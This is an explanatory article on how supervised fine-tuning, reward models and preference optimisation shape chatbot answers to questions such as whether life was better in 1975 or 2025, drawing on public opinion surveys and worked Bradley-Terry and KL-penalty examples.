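# How preference training shapes chatbot answers on whether one historical era was better than another

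## Era comparisons, chatbot answers and how preference training works

An era comparison asks whether one period was better than another, with no agreed standard of "better". An example is "Was life better in 1975 than in 2025?" People disagree about the answer. *Is Life Getting Better?* (2025), an Ipsos survey of 30 countries, found that 44% of adults would rather have been born in 1975 and 24% in 2025. A chatbot asked such a question may decline to answer, list points for each side, or lean towards one era through the facts it selects. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and this training is one possible explanation for how they respond.

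Part of the 1975 question is factual. Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from 72.6 years in 1975 (CDC, *Health, United States, 2016*) to a record 79 years in 2024 (CDC, *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline*, 2026). The death rate fell by another 4.6% in 2025 (Tsai, *Provisional Data*, 2026), so life expectancy that year was probably higher still. After adjustment for inflation, median family income rose 58% between 1975 and 2025, from $69,850 to $110,500 (FRED, *Real Median Family Income in the United States*, 2026), and median personal income rose 63%, from $28,840 to $46,960 (FRED, *Real Median Personal Income in the United States*, 2026).

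Even these figures depend on choices about method. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2025) defines life expectancy as the number of years an average baby would live if the death rates of its birth year applied throughout its life. Americans born in 1975 have mostly lived under later, lower death rates, so the 1975 figure describes conditions in that year better than it describes their lives. The national average for 1975 also combines very different figures for White Americans (73.4 years) and Black Americans (66.8 years). The income series joins two price indexes at the year 2000. Statisticians can use evidence to debate these choices, and a careful answer can state them.

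The rest of the question is a value judgement. Two people can accept every number above and still disagree, because one puts health and income first and the other cares more about how safe the streets felt or how people treated their neighbours. In *Value Drifts*, a study of how training changes a model's opinions, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) similarly call a prompt value-laden if it requires a normative judgement and factual if recall is enough. Asking for the current immigration rate is factual, while asking whether to stop immigration is value-laden. An era comparison is value-laden by that test, although most good answers to it contain facts.

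### Four kinds of answer

The four sample answers that follow are inventions for illustration. No chatbot produced them.

A *refusal* declines to address the question:

> "I can't judge whether one period was better than another, but I can look up a figure for either year."

A *hedged answer* discusses the question but takes no side, usually by listing considerations for each:

> "It depends on what matters most to you, such as health or a sense of safety. People lived longer and had higher incomes in 2025, but many people think of 1975 as a happier and safer time."

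A *committed answer* says which era was better:

> "Life was better in 2025. People lived longer and earned more, and for most of them those gains outweighed the losses."

An answer can also be hedged in form and slanted in substance:

> "There are good arguments on both sides. Since 1975, life expectancy in the United States has risen by more than six years and the typical family's income has grown by 58% after inflation. Healthcare has also improved. Some people do feel nostalgic for a slower pace of life."

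This last sample counts as a hedged answer because it states no verdict. But it puts the case for 2025 first and includes numbers, while the case for 1975 is one sentence about a feeling that "some people" have. *Value framing* is the choice of standards, facts, order and wording that makes one verdict look more natural, even if the answer never states it. An answer could instead favor 1975 by opening with happiness, safe streets and a cleaner environment, and mentioning longer lives at the end. A fact-checker might pass both versions, since the slant comes from selection and emphasis.

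*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a study of political content inside a language model, illustrates the general point with abortion. A model that has learned the arguments must still choose whether to lead with rights or risks, write one paragraph or five, and name specific laws or speak generally. Tam considers all these framing choices value-laden, whether or not anyone intended them to be. If that is right, the plainer hedged sample above has a framing too, since it uses four standards and omits others, such as equality or political freedom. Value framing is therefore a matter of degree. It is also harder to measure than refusal, because measuring a slant requires some view of what an even-handed answer would contain.

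Some researchers sort answers differently. Bhatia and colleagues use three stances (support, neutral and oppose), and their neutral class can include both refusals and hedged answers. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, defines refusals as responses that decline to answer, but in a multiple-choice test of stereotypes the refusal is the option "Unknown", which is sometimes the correct answer. A finding that training makes a model "more neutral" can therefore mean that the model discusses contested questions more evenly or that it stops discussing them.

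### From predicting text to pleasing raters

A chatbot starts as a *base model*, which a developer trains only to predict text, mostly from the internet. It has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large base model receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the name George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, federal funding rules and fragments of web pages. A version of the same model with further training gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

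A base model often continues text on contested subjects in a partisan voice. Tam gave unfinished sentences to the base and finished versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The side it took changed from prompt to prompt. The finished version described the health proposal neutrally and introduced abortion as a complex topic with arguments for and against. Committed text became hedged text at some point in training, but several things happen between the two versions, and this comparison alone does not show which of them mattered.

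The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the developer trains the base model to imitate example answers. The model still learns by predicting text, but the text now consists of questions paired with good replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard recipe at OpenAI, with a model called InstructGPT. Contractors wrote many of the example answers, and the training set covered about 13,000 prompts. Anyone who writes an example answer to a contested question has to decide whether to take a side, so SFT can teach hedging before anyone rates the model's answers.

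The next step is to collect *preference data*, records of which of two or more answers a rater liked better. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They had passed a screening test that covered sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful output, and they worked from detailed written instructions. Their rankings therefore mixed personal taste with company guidance.

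A ranking records which answer a rater preferred, but not why. A rater who prefers a hedged answer to a committed one may value its balance, politeness, length or accuracy, and the ranking is the same in each case. Ouyang and colleagues separately had raters mark whether an answer "expresses opinion" or "expresses moral judgment". Both were too rare in their data to show reliable differences between models, so the study provides little evidence on whether its raters favoured neutrality. Ouyang and colleagues called for more work on inputs where people disagree about the desired behaviour, and era comparisons are inputs of that kind.

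### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula

People cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training. Developers therefore use the preference data to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score predicting how raters would judge it. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the probability that a rater prefers A is

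P(A beats B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero into one half.

Suppose a reward model gives the hedged sample answer a score of 1.2 and the committed one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that raters will prefer the hedged answer 69% of the time. If the refusal scores −1.0, its gap to the hedged answer is 2.2, and raters should prefer the hedged answer about 90% of the time. Adding five points to every score would leave these predictions unchanged, because only the differences matter. Ouyang and colleagues describe the difference as the log odds of preference, which is the same relation solved for the difference. Odds of 69 to 31 are about 2.2 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.2 is about 0.8.

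Training runs this calculation in reverse, starting with the raters' choices and adjusting the scores until the predicted probabilities fit them. Each recorded choice adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of that choice. In the example, a rater who picks the hedged answer adds 0.37, and one who picks the committed answer adds 1.17. If 69 of 100 raters prefer the hedged answer, a score gap of 0.8 minimizes the total penalty.

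The resulting reward model predicts raters' choices only roughly. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of raters left out of training. That small drop suggests the models had learned more than individual raters' quirks. But both groups were contractors on the same project, so the test does not show that the scores would fit the general public. A high score means that raters of this kind would probably have liked an answer, but not that the answer is right about 1975.

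### Preference optimisation and what has joined it

*Preference optimisation* trains the chatbot towards answers that raters prefer. In the 2022 recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty that grows as the model moves away from its SFT version limits how far the model can change to raise its score. If hedged answers score higher, the model will hedge more often, and its answers need not preserve the 69 to 31 split among the raters.

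Lambert explains that preference training could matter so much for manner because it works on whole answers and shows which kinds to avoid as well as which to favour, whereas SFT teaches a model to reproduce particular text piece by piece. Whether an answer takes a side and which era it discusses first are properties of whole answers. Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining faults. That observation is consistent with ratings encouraging hedging, but it concerned simple questions, and it alone does not show whether the hedging came from the ratings or the example answers.

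Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a chatbot directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula but calculates an answer's score from how much more likely the chatbot is to write that answer than a fixed earlier copy of it was. Training on a comparison then raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

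As of 2026, "trained on human ratings" describes only part of how a chatbot is made. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that commercial developers rarely run the stages just once in order and instead keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies. It also lists preferences from an AI judge as a source of training data. These are cheap to produce in quantity but can pass on the judge's own biases. A newer method uses checkable rewards, which give the model credit if a program passes its tests or a final answer matches a known one. Tam points out that this method trains the current generation of reasoning models and that developers often combine it with the others. For example, the open Tülu 3 recipe runs SFT, then DPO, then checkable rewards. An era comparison has no known answer to match, so checkable rewards cannot directly grade a verdict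 on 1975. They could still affect the verdict indirectly by changing how the model reasons and writes in general.

### What the ratings could explain

If a chatbot answers the 1975 question with "it depends on what you value", it is hard to tell which part of the answer comes from ratings, because pretraining text, example answers, written rules or the wording of the question could each produce the same sentence alone, as could ratings. The internet contains many articles that weigh the past against the present. The example answers may have hedged, and they may come from an older chatbot that ratings had already shaped. For example, one SFT dataset in the experiments of Bhatia and colleagues consists of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A company may also have a written rule against taking sides, and may apply it through example answers, instructions to raters or an AI judge.

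The format of the question also matters. An *open-ended format* lets the model answer in its own words, while a *forced-choice format* requires it to pick a listed option, which rules out "it depends". Tam suggests that the left-leaning bias reported in many earlier studies may partly reflect forced-choice tests, because a model that must agree or disagree cannot give the balanced reply it would otherwise write. This explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test, since Tam used only open-ended prompts.

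The effect of ratings is the difference between a chatbot's answer and the answer it would have given if its training had left out only the ratings. Nobody outside the companies can observe that second answer for a commercial chatbot. Comparing a base model with its finished version does not isolate the effect, because the finished version has also been through SFT. SFT and ratings are especially hard to separate in Llama 3.1. Meta alternated SFT and DPO with rejection sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers and the chatbot learns to imitate it, so ratings also influenced which examples the chatbot copied. Bhatia and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect by testing saved copies of a model throughout SFT and preference optimisation, but they leave the contribution of pretraining to future work, and their questions concern topics such as immigration and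 abortion.

Different features of a reply may also have different sources. Raters might reward opening with "it depends," while the tendency to lead with life expectancy comes from pretraining text. In that case, removing the ratings would make the chatbot more likely to name a winner but would leave the values it uses to compare the eras largely unchanged.

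## How the public answers when asked whether the past was better

Surveys show how people compare eras, which provides a reference point for a chatbot's answers. Ipsos asked 23,772 adults its question about being born in 1975 or 2025 between 22 August and 5 September 2025. In the results, 44% chose 1975, 24% chose 2025, and 32% chose neither year. These shares are the question's *survey distribution*, which includes every answer respondents gave, including "don't know".

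South Korea was the only country where more people chose 2025 (44%) than 1975 (19%). At the other end, 57% of French respondents chose 1975 and 14% chose 2025. In the United States, 49% chose 1975 and 20% chose 2025. Ipsos's country manager in South Korea attributes the Korean result to rapid growth within a single generation and to political freedoms that earlier Koreans lacked. The 30-country average is not weighted by population, and in 12 of the countries the sample is more urban, educated or affluent than the public, so the average is not an estimate for the world.

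Age made a large difference. Among Baby Boomers (born 1945 to 1965), 54% chose 1975 and 11% chose 2025, and the figures for Generation X (born 1966 to 1979) were almost the same. Generation Z (born 1996 to 2012) preferred 2025 by 38% to 34%. These answers only partly measure what people think of life in each year, because respondents were choosing a year to be born. For someone in Generation X, choosing 1975 means choosing something close to the life they have had. The choice also covers the decades after birth, and a child born in 2025 faces the rest of this century, so some respondents may have chosen 1975 because they fear the future.

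### The verdict depends on the standard

Ipsos also asked how seven aspects of life in the respondent's country compared with 1975. The averages point in different directions.

| Standard | Better in 1975 | Better in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the environment | 61% | 18% |
| How happy people are | 55% | 16% |
| Feeling safe on the streets | 55% | 20% |
| Living without fear of war or conflict | 40% | 23% |
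| People's living standards | 38% | 38% |
| Quality of education | 35% | 40% |
| Quality of healthcare | 24% | 52% |

The same respondents rated the present most favourably on healthcare, where they preferred 2025 by 28 points, and least favourably on the environment, where they preferred 1975 by 43 points. A chatbot's choice to open with medicine or pollution therefore determines whether its answer starts with the present's best or worst subject in the public's view.

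Respondents overall split evenly on living standards, but countries differed widely. In South Korea 80% said living standards were better in 2025, while in France 59% said they were better in 1975. Half of American respondents chose 1975 and only a quarter chose 2025, despite the large rise in real family income. Some of those respondents may not know that incomes rose. Others may count housing or job security as part of living standards, in which case income figures alone cannot show whether they are wrong.

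### "People like you" and the mood of the moment

In 2017 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked nearly 43,000 people in 38 countries whether life was better or worse than 50 years earlier "for people like them". In Vietnam 88% said better, as did 69% in India and 68% in South Korea. In Venezuela only 10% said better and 72% said worse. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 41% saying worse and 37% better.

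The answers closely followed views of the current economy. Across countries, the share of people who called the economy good had a correlation of 0.68 with the share who said life had improved. Views of the economy therefore account statistically for about 46% of the variation between countries. Among individuals, those with a positive view of the economy were 30 percentage points more likely to say that life had improved, after Pew controlled for income, education, gender and age.

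That correlation does not prove that mood changes people's view of the past. Vietnam had grown much richer and had left a war behind, which could explain both why Vietnamese people were satisfied with the economy and how they judged the past. American party politics provides a better test, because a change of president can change people's mood without changing the previous 50 years. In a Pew survey that The Washington Times (2016) reported during Barack Obama's presidency, 66% of Republican voters and 28% of Democratic voters said that life had become worse for people like them. By the summer of 2017, after Donald Trump's election, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that life had improved.

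The parties had changed places again by 2021, when Joe Biden was president. Daniller (2023), in *Americans take a dim view of the nation's future*, reports that the share of Republicans who said life was worse rose from 59% in summer 2021 to 72% in spring 2023. Among Democrats it rose from 30% to 43%. Overall, 58% of Americans in the 2023 survey said life was worse, 23% said it was better and 19% said it was about the same. The "worse" share had grown by 15 points in less than two years, too fast to be explained by people reassessing the 1970s. Inflation and the aftermath of the pandemic are possible causes, but the survey does not test them.

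More recent polling suggests that the public mood still depends heavily on who governs. *On the Country's 250th Anniversary, the American People Are in a Sour Mood* (Smith, Cooperman and Deane, 2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats were satisfied with the country's direction in January 2026. Four years earlier, under Biden, the figures were 10% and 29%. In December 2025, 59% of all adults said the country's best years were behind it. That question concerns the future as much as the past, so the result does not update the 50-year comparison.

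Respondents asked about "people like you" are also judging different histories. In South Africa, where apartheid was in force 50 years before the 2017 survey, 52% of Black respondents said life had improved for people like them, compared with 27% of white respondents. Both groups could be right about their own experience. In the 2023 American survey, 63% of white adults answered "worse" and 20% "better", compared with 41% and 33% of Black adults. Ipsos asked about "your country", which gives everyone the same subject but leaves each respondent to decide whose experience counts. Users who ask a chatbot whether life was better in 1975 rarely specify whether they mean for people like them or for their country.

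These differences can produce opposite results in the same country. In Sweden, 64% told Pew in 2017 that life had improved for people like them, but in an Ipsos survey in 2025, 51% chose to be born in 1975 and 23% in 2025. Swedes may have become gloomier in the eight years between the surveys, so wording alone may not explain the reversal.

### What the list of options does

In the summer of 2025, shortly before Ipsos ran its own American survey, Pew asked 9,916 American adults when they would live if they could choose. Pew Research Center's *Far more Americans say they'd like to live in the past* (2025) reports that 45% chose the past, 40% the present and 14% the future. Only 20% wanted to go back 50 years or more, and the other 25% preferred a more recent past.

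Similar shares of people chose the past in both surveys, 45% in Pew's and 49% in Ipsos's, but twice as many chose the present in Pew's, 40% against 20%. This is probably in part because Pew's option of living "in the present" lets people keep their own lives, whereas Ipsos's option of being born in 2025 means starting again in an uncertain world. Pew's list also let people choose the 1990s without choosing the 1970s. If a user asks a chatbot only about 1975 and 2025, the question doesn't show whether the user is thinking of 1995.

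The share who take no side depends on the options too. The exact wording in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 175* (2025) shows five periods and no "not sure" option. Only 1% of respondents gave no answer, including those who said over the telephone that they did not know. In the Ipsos survey, 31% of Americans took neither side. The surveys differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that many people will name an era if the questionnaire gives them no easy way to avoid choosing. This matters for judging hedged answers, because a survey without a neutral option can make the public look more decided than it is, and forced-choice tests of chatbots have the same weakness.

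### Comparing life under two regimes

Other surveys compare political systems instead of dates. In June and July 2025, the pollster INSCOP Research interviewed 1,505 Romanians by telephone. Agerpres, the national news agency, reports that 48.4% said life was better under the communist government, which fell in 1989, and 34.7% said it was worse. A state institute that investigates communist crimes commissioned the survey and had no obvious interest in that result, so deliberate steering of the answers is less likely.

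According to slides from INSCOP Research (2023), 44.4% of respondents in 2013 and 46.4% in 2023 said that people lived better before 1989. Each increase is smaller than the surveys' margins of error, which are between two and three points, so nostalgia may be growing slowly or stable. About 6% of respondents in each of the two earlier surveys gave no opinion.

Romanians also judged the past differently depending on the standard. Romania Insider reports that in 2025, 75.1% of respondents thought public safety was better before 1989 and 65.1% thought there was less corruption, but 80.9% said there was less freedom. Since 48.4% said life was better, at least 29% of the sample must have said both that people were less free and that they lived better. Those respondents agree with the regime's critics that people had less freedom, but disagree about how much that should count against safety, food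 or work.

Answers about the past can depend on whether the question asks for a comparison, as a Spanish survey shows. In October 2025 the state pollster, CIS, asked whether the years of Francisco Franco's dictatorship had been very bad, bad, good or very good for Spain. Ara's *On those who think that Franco's regime was "good" or "very good"* (2025) reports that 21.3% answered good or very good and 65.5% answered bad or very bad. When the survey asked people to compare the dictatorship with today's democracy, 74.6% said democracy was better or much better (CIS, 2025). At least 9% of respondents therefore preferred democracy without calling the Franco years bad. A chatbot that treats "Was the Franco era good?" and "Was it better than today?" as the same question would misread these people's views.

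Few of these answers rest on memory alone. INSCOP asked Romanians in 2023 to answer from their "experience or information", so they could draw on hearsay as well as memory. In the Ipsos countries, 72% of the population was born after 1975 and can know that year only second-hand, from sources such as parents, school and films. Young people with no memory of an era sometimes like it least. Pulse-Z reports that Romanians under 30 were the most critical of communism in the 2025 survey. In the Ipsos countries, Generation Z was the least attracted to 1975.

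Living through an earlier period also does not always make people nostalgic for it. In Pew's 2017 survey, 66% of British adults under 30 said that life had improved, against 41% of those aged 50 and over. In South Korea, the older group was more positive, with 73% saying that life was better, against 59% of the younger group. Many older Koreans remember when the country was poor. But the comparison cannot separate memory of an era from fondness for one's own youth, because both change with age.

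### Where the majority is wrong about the facts

Ipsos also tested whether respondents knew how life expectancy in their country had changed between 1975 and 2025. Mexicans guessed on average that it had fallen from 71.8 years to 68.5, when it had actually risen from 61.9 to 75.4. Americans knew it had risen but guessed a gain of three years, from 70 to 73, when the gain was about seven on Ipsos's figures.

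Some of these errors make the past look worse than it was. In every country, people underestimated the world's adult literacy rate in both years, when it was 65% and 88%. Ipsos also does not show whether the people who guessed worst were the ones who chose 1975, so correcting the guesses might not change many preferences. Still, a chatbot that copied the public's beliefs about life expectancy would give its users false information, whichever era it called better.

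The best-known argument that the public misjudges the past concerns morals. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 survey questions that pollsters asked a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined, and this tendency was about as strong in the early surveys as in the late ones. Questions from 59 other countries gave similar results. People did recognise some specific improvements, and 59%, for example, said that the treatment of African Americans had improved.

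The two psychologists then looked for signs of a real decline. They gathered 107 questions that surveys had repeated at least ten years apart. The questions were about current behaviour, such as whether people had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue, and about 4.5 million people had answered them between 1965 and 2020. If morals had been falling for decades, the answers should have worsened. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. Mastroianni and Gilbert also cite a study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. Cooperation in experiments with the game rose between 1956 and 2017.

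Mastroianni and Gilbert propose that two biases combine to produce the perceived decline. People hear more bad news than good about strangers, which makes the present look worse, and their bad memories fade faster than their good ones, which makes the past look better. If so, the perceived decline should weaken for times that people cannot remember. To test this, they asked 387 Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.27 for 2021, 4.96 for the year the respondent turned 20 and 5.13 for the year of birth. It was almost the same, 5.14, for 20 years before birth. Respondents of different ages thus placed the start of the decline around their own birth.

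Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) repeated this experiment with 533 people and found the same pattern, so the perception is well established. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) uses this perception to test whether talking to a model trained on pre-1930 text changes people's view of the past. But the replication tested only what people believe, and the claim that they are mistaken has attracted more criticism.

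Scott Alexander, in the essay *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, notes that most of the behaviour questions cover only about 2000 to 2015, while people who miss the good old days usually mean an earlier period. In the one series from the 1960s, respondents were asked whether they were afraid to walk alone near home at night. The share who said yes only rose from 34% to 37%, while the rate of violent crime rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. Alexander suggests that many people had moved to safer suburbs, in which case their answers could have stayed steady even though behaviour had changed.

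His most serious objection is statistical. The share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% over roughly 50 years, yet the year explained only 0.8% of the variation, and the original analysis classed the change as negligible. Both figures can be correct. If trust falls in a straight line by 15 points and each year has the same number of respondents, the variance due to the year is 0.15² / 12, or about 0.0019. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer that averages 37.5% "yes" is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234, so the year accounts for about 0.8% of it.

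The percentage is tiny because individuals in any one year differ so much from one another, so it is a poor measure of how far the average has moved. By the same arithmetic, 0.3% of the variation on an evenly divided question is compatible with a change of about nine percentage points. Mastroianni and Gilbert's figures therefore rule out a collapse in everyday decency, but not a moderate decline on some measures. Trust appears to be one of them, since Smith and colleagues also report that Americans have come to trust each other less in recent decades.

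Alexander also suggests that people perceive a decline because they learn their moral standards when young and society then drifts away from them. Someone who grew up valuing churchgoing, chastity and hard work could correctly observe a decline in all three. Mastroianni and Gilbert can reply that they define morality mainly as how people treat each other, and that most of their own experiments asked about kindness and honesty. But they also asked how "good" people were, and many respondents would count religious or sexual conduct as part of being good.

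Alexander's account fits another of the experiments less well. Respondents said that people in general had become less kind and honest between 2005 and 2020, but that the people they knew personally throughout that period had improved. If changing standards were the whole explanation, friends and relatives should have seemed worse too, unless people choose friends who share their standards. Biased news about strangers explains the difference more directly. Both explanations may be partly right, and to the extent that Alexander's is, an apparent factual error about the past is a disagreement over what counts as moral.

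## What optimising for average ratings does to a divided opinion

Suppose a company hires raters who divide over the 1975 question as the Ipsos respondents did, with 44% favouring "1975", 24% favouring "2025" and 32% favouring neither. Judging by the mathematics of preference optimisation, a chatbot trained on their ratings would probably give nearly everyone the same answer, rather than say "1975" to 44% of users. Which answer it gives depends on how people who prefer one era feel about an answer that takes no side, which the survey did not measure.

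### The objective and its solution

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as a score minus a penalty. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for the chatbot that maximises

E[R(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here y is an answer to a given question, π(y) is the probability that the chatbot writes it, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model, usually the SFT version, would have written it. R(y) is the reward model's score, and E[R(y)] is the average score over the answers the chatbot writes. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the chatbot has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the chatbot's answers, and it is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this movement. According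 to Lambert, most RLHF projects still used a penalty of this kind in 2026.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its score divided by β, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If two answers have equal scores, the odds between them don't change. If one scores higher, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however well it scores. DPO aims at the same solution.

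A small β turns modest majorities into near-certainties. The gap between two answers' scores is the log odds that raters prefer one to the other, so dividing it by β raises those odds to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which makes the exponent between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally likely before training, a β of 0.1 gives that answer a probability of 99.9999%. A 51 to 49 split becomes about 60 to 40 at β = 0.1 and 98 to 2 at β = 0.01. With no penalty at all (β = 0), the majority's answer would always win, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows for the same 51 to 49 split.

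These figures apply to scores on the Bradley-Terry scale. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so β values aren't directly comparable between projects that scale their rewards differently.

Developers have good reason to want this sharpening on most questions. If 80% of raters prefer the correct answer to a sum, developers don't want the chatbot to give the wrong one 20% of the time. But the formula sharpens answers to a question about 1975 in the same way.

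### A worked example with three answers

Suppose there are three possible answers, "1975", "2025" and a hedged one, and the starting model is equally likely to write each. Among the raters, 44% favour 1975, 24% favour 2025, and 32% favour neither year. This last group likes the hedged answer best and is indifferent between the other two. In the first case, everyone who favours a year ranks the hedged answer second. The hedged answer then beats "1975" in 56% of comparisons (32 + 24) and "2025" in 76% (32 + 44). "1975" beats "2025" in 60% (44 + 16), because the indifferent raters divide evenly.

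If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are 0.45 for the hedged answer, 0.06 for "1975" and −0.51 for "2025". The fit is imperfect because one score per answer cannot reproduce all three percentages. For example, these scores predict that the hedged answer beats "1975" 60% of the time, but the figure in the data is 56%.

Putting the rewards into the solution gives the hedged answer a probability of 49% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. The probabilities differ because β scales the penalty for KL divergence. Going from equal thirds to 98% hedged raises the average reward by about 0.44 and produces a KL divergence of about 1.00. The penalty for that divergence is about 0.10 at β = 0.1, well below the gain in reward, but about 1.00 at β = 1, which exceeds the gain.

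Now assume instead that everyone who favours an era dislikes hedging and ranks the hedged answer last. The hedged answer then wins only 32% of its comparisons against each of the other two answers. The rewards become 0.39 for "1975", 0.11 for "2025" and −0.50 for the hedged answer, and at β = 0.1 the chatbot says "1975" 94% of the time.

| Answer | Raters' first choice | Hedging ranked second, β = 1 | Hedging ranked second, β = 0.1 | Hedging ranked last, β = 1 | Hedging ranked last, β = 0.1 |
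| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "1975" | 44% | 33% | 2% | 46% | 94% |
| "2025" | 24% | 19% | under 0.1% | 35% | 6% |
| Hedged | 32% | 49% | 98% | 19% | under 0.1% |

The first choices are identical throughout, so a survey of first choices could not predict which answer the training would favour. This is also true when raters in the same camp rank hedging differently. If 60% of the raters in each era's camp put hedging second and the other 40% put it last, "1975" gets about 76% at β = 0.1. If 80% put it second, the hedged answer gets about 79%. The favoured answer changes when about 70% put hedging second.

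All these rankings are assumptions, because Ipsos did not ask how people would rate a chatbot's reply. Someone who chose neither year might still find a hedged answer irritating. Testing whether real raters like hedging requires rating data.

The example also starts from equal probabilities, which real models rarely have. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers from two small models and found that the starting model often assigned one answer in a pair a far higher probability than the other. They suggest length is part of the reason, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words and shrinks quickly as the text grows.

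A strong enough habit in the starting model can persist despite the ratings. Suppose SFT has taught the model to hedge so consistently that it writes "1975" once in a million answers, and "2025" equally rarely. Even if raters rank hedging last, the solution at β = 0.1 gives "1975" a probability of less than 1%. But if the starting model writes "1975" 5% of the time, the same ratings make it the dominant answer.

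The solution describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. PPO only approximates it, and developers often stop training early. Real preference data may also contain little disagreement to amplify. When Bhatia and colleagues trained models on a standard preference dataset, stances changed little and neutrality fell slightly. This was mostly because the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions, and the formula implies little change when scores are nearly equal.

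### Pooled ratings work like an election

The reward model discards much of the disagreement before β has any effect. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that influences a rating but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's own opinion of 1975 and their reason for preferring an answer are both hidden context, because the reward model receives only the question and the answers.

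They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives, with indifference counting as half a win. In the worked example where people who favour a year rank hedging second, the hedged answer wins 66% of its comparisons, "1975" wins 52% and "2025" wins 32%. Where they rank hedging last, "1975" wins 64%, "2025" wins 54% and the hedged answer wins 32%. Both orders match the fitted rewards.

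Borda count tends to favour compromises, because an answer that many people rank second can collect more wins than one that some love and others reject. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that it can even fail to choose an answer that beats every rival head to head. This happens in the 1975 example if 72% of the committed raters put hedging second and the rest put it last. A narrow majority of all raters (50.7%) then prefers "1975" to the hedged answer, and "1975" also beats "2025". Optimisation would still favour the hedged answer, which has the highest Borda count because it beats "2025" by a wider margin than "1975" does.

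Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users slightly prefer replies that omit the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, while the poorer minority badly needs to know about it. The chatbot learns to omit the grant, although including it would do more good overall. The same could happen with a question about historical eras if most raters mildly enjoyed a nostalgic answer and a minority, remembering discrimination, found it offensive. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average strength of feeling from comparisons alone.

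They also say the problem disappears if disagreement is random noise that affects every answer alike, because the reward model then ranks answers by their average value to raters. That assumption is plausible for two phrasings of the same fact, but much less so for the 1975 question, where people who like an answer that favours one side tend to dislike an answer that favours the other.

Like voters under a Borda count, raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences. When both camps rank the hedged answer second and it wins, three-quarters of the 1975 camp could make "1975" win instead by falsely ranking the hedged answer last. If the whole camp did so, their false votes would make "2025" the winner. Contractors who follow written instructions and never see the totals are unlikely to coordinate like this, but members of the public who rate answers on a political subject might try.

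The comparison with elections is limited because the Borda proof assumes unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs from a fixed list of answers. In practice, there are countless ways to write a hedged answer. Dai and Fleisig, whose work *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* discusses, also observe that the model supplying the candidate answers changes as developers collect more data. The proof is therefore more useful for predicting which kinds of answer pooled ratings favour than for predicting exact scores.

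### Training methods that keep the spread

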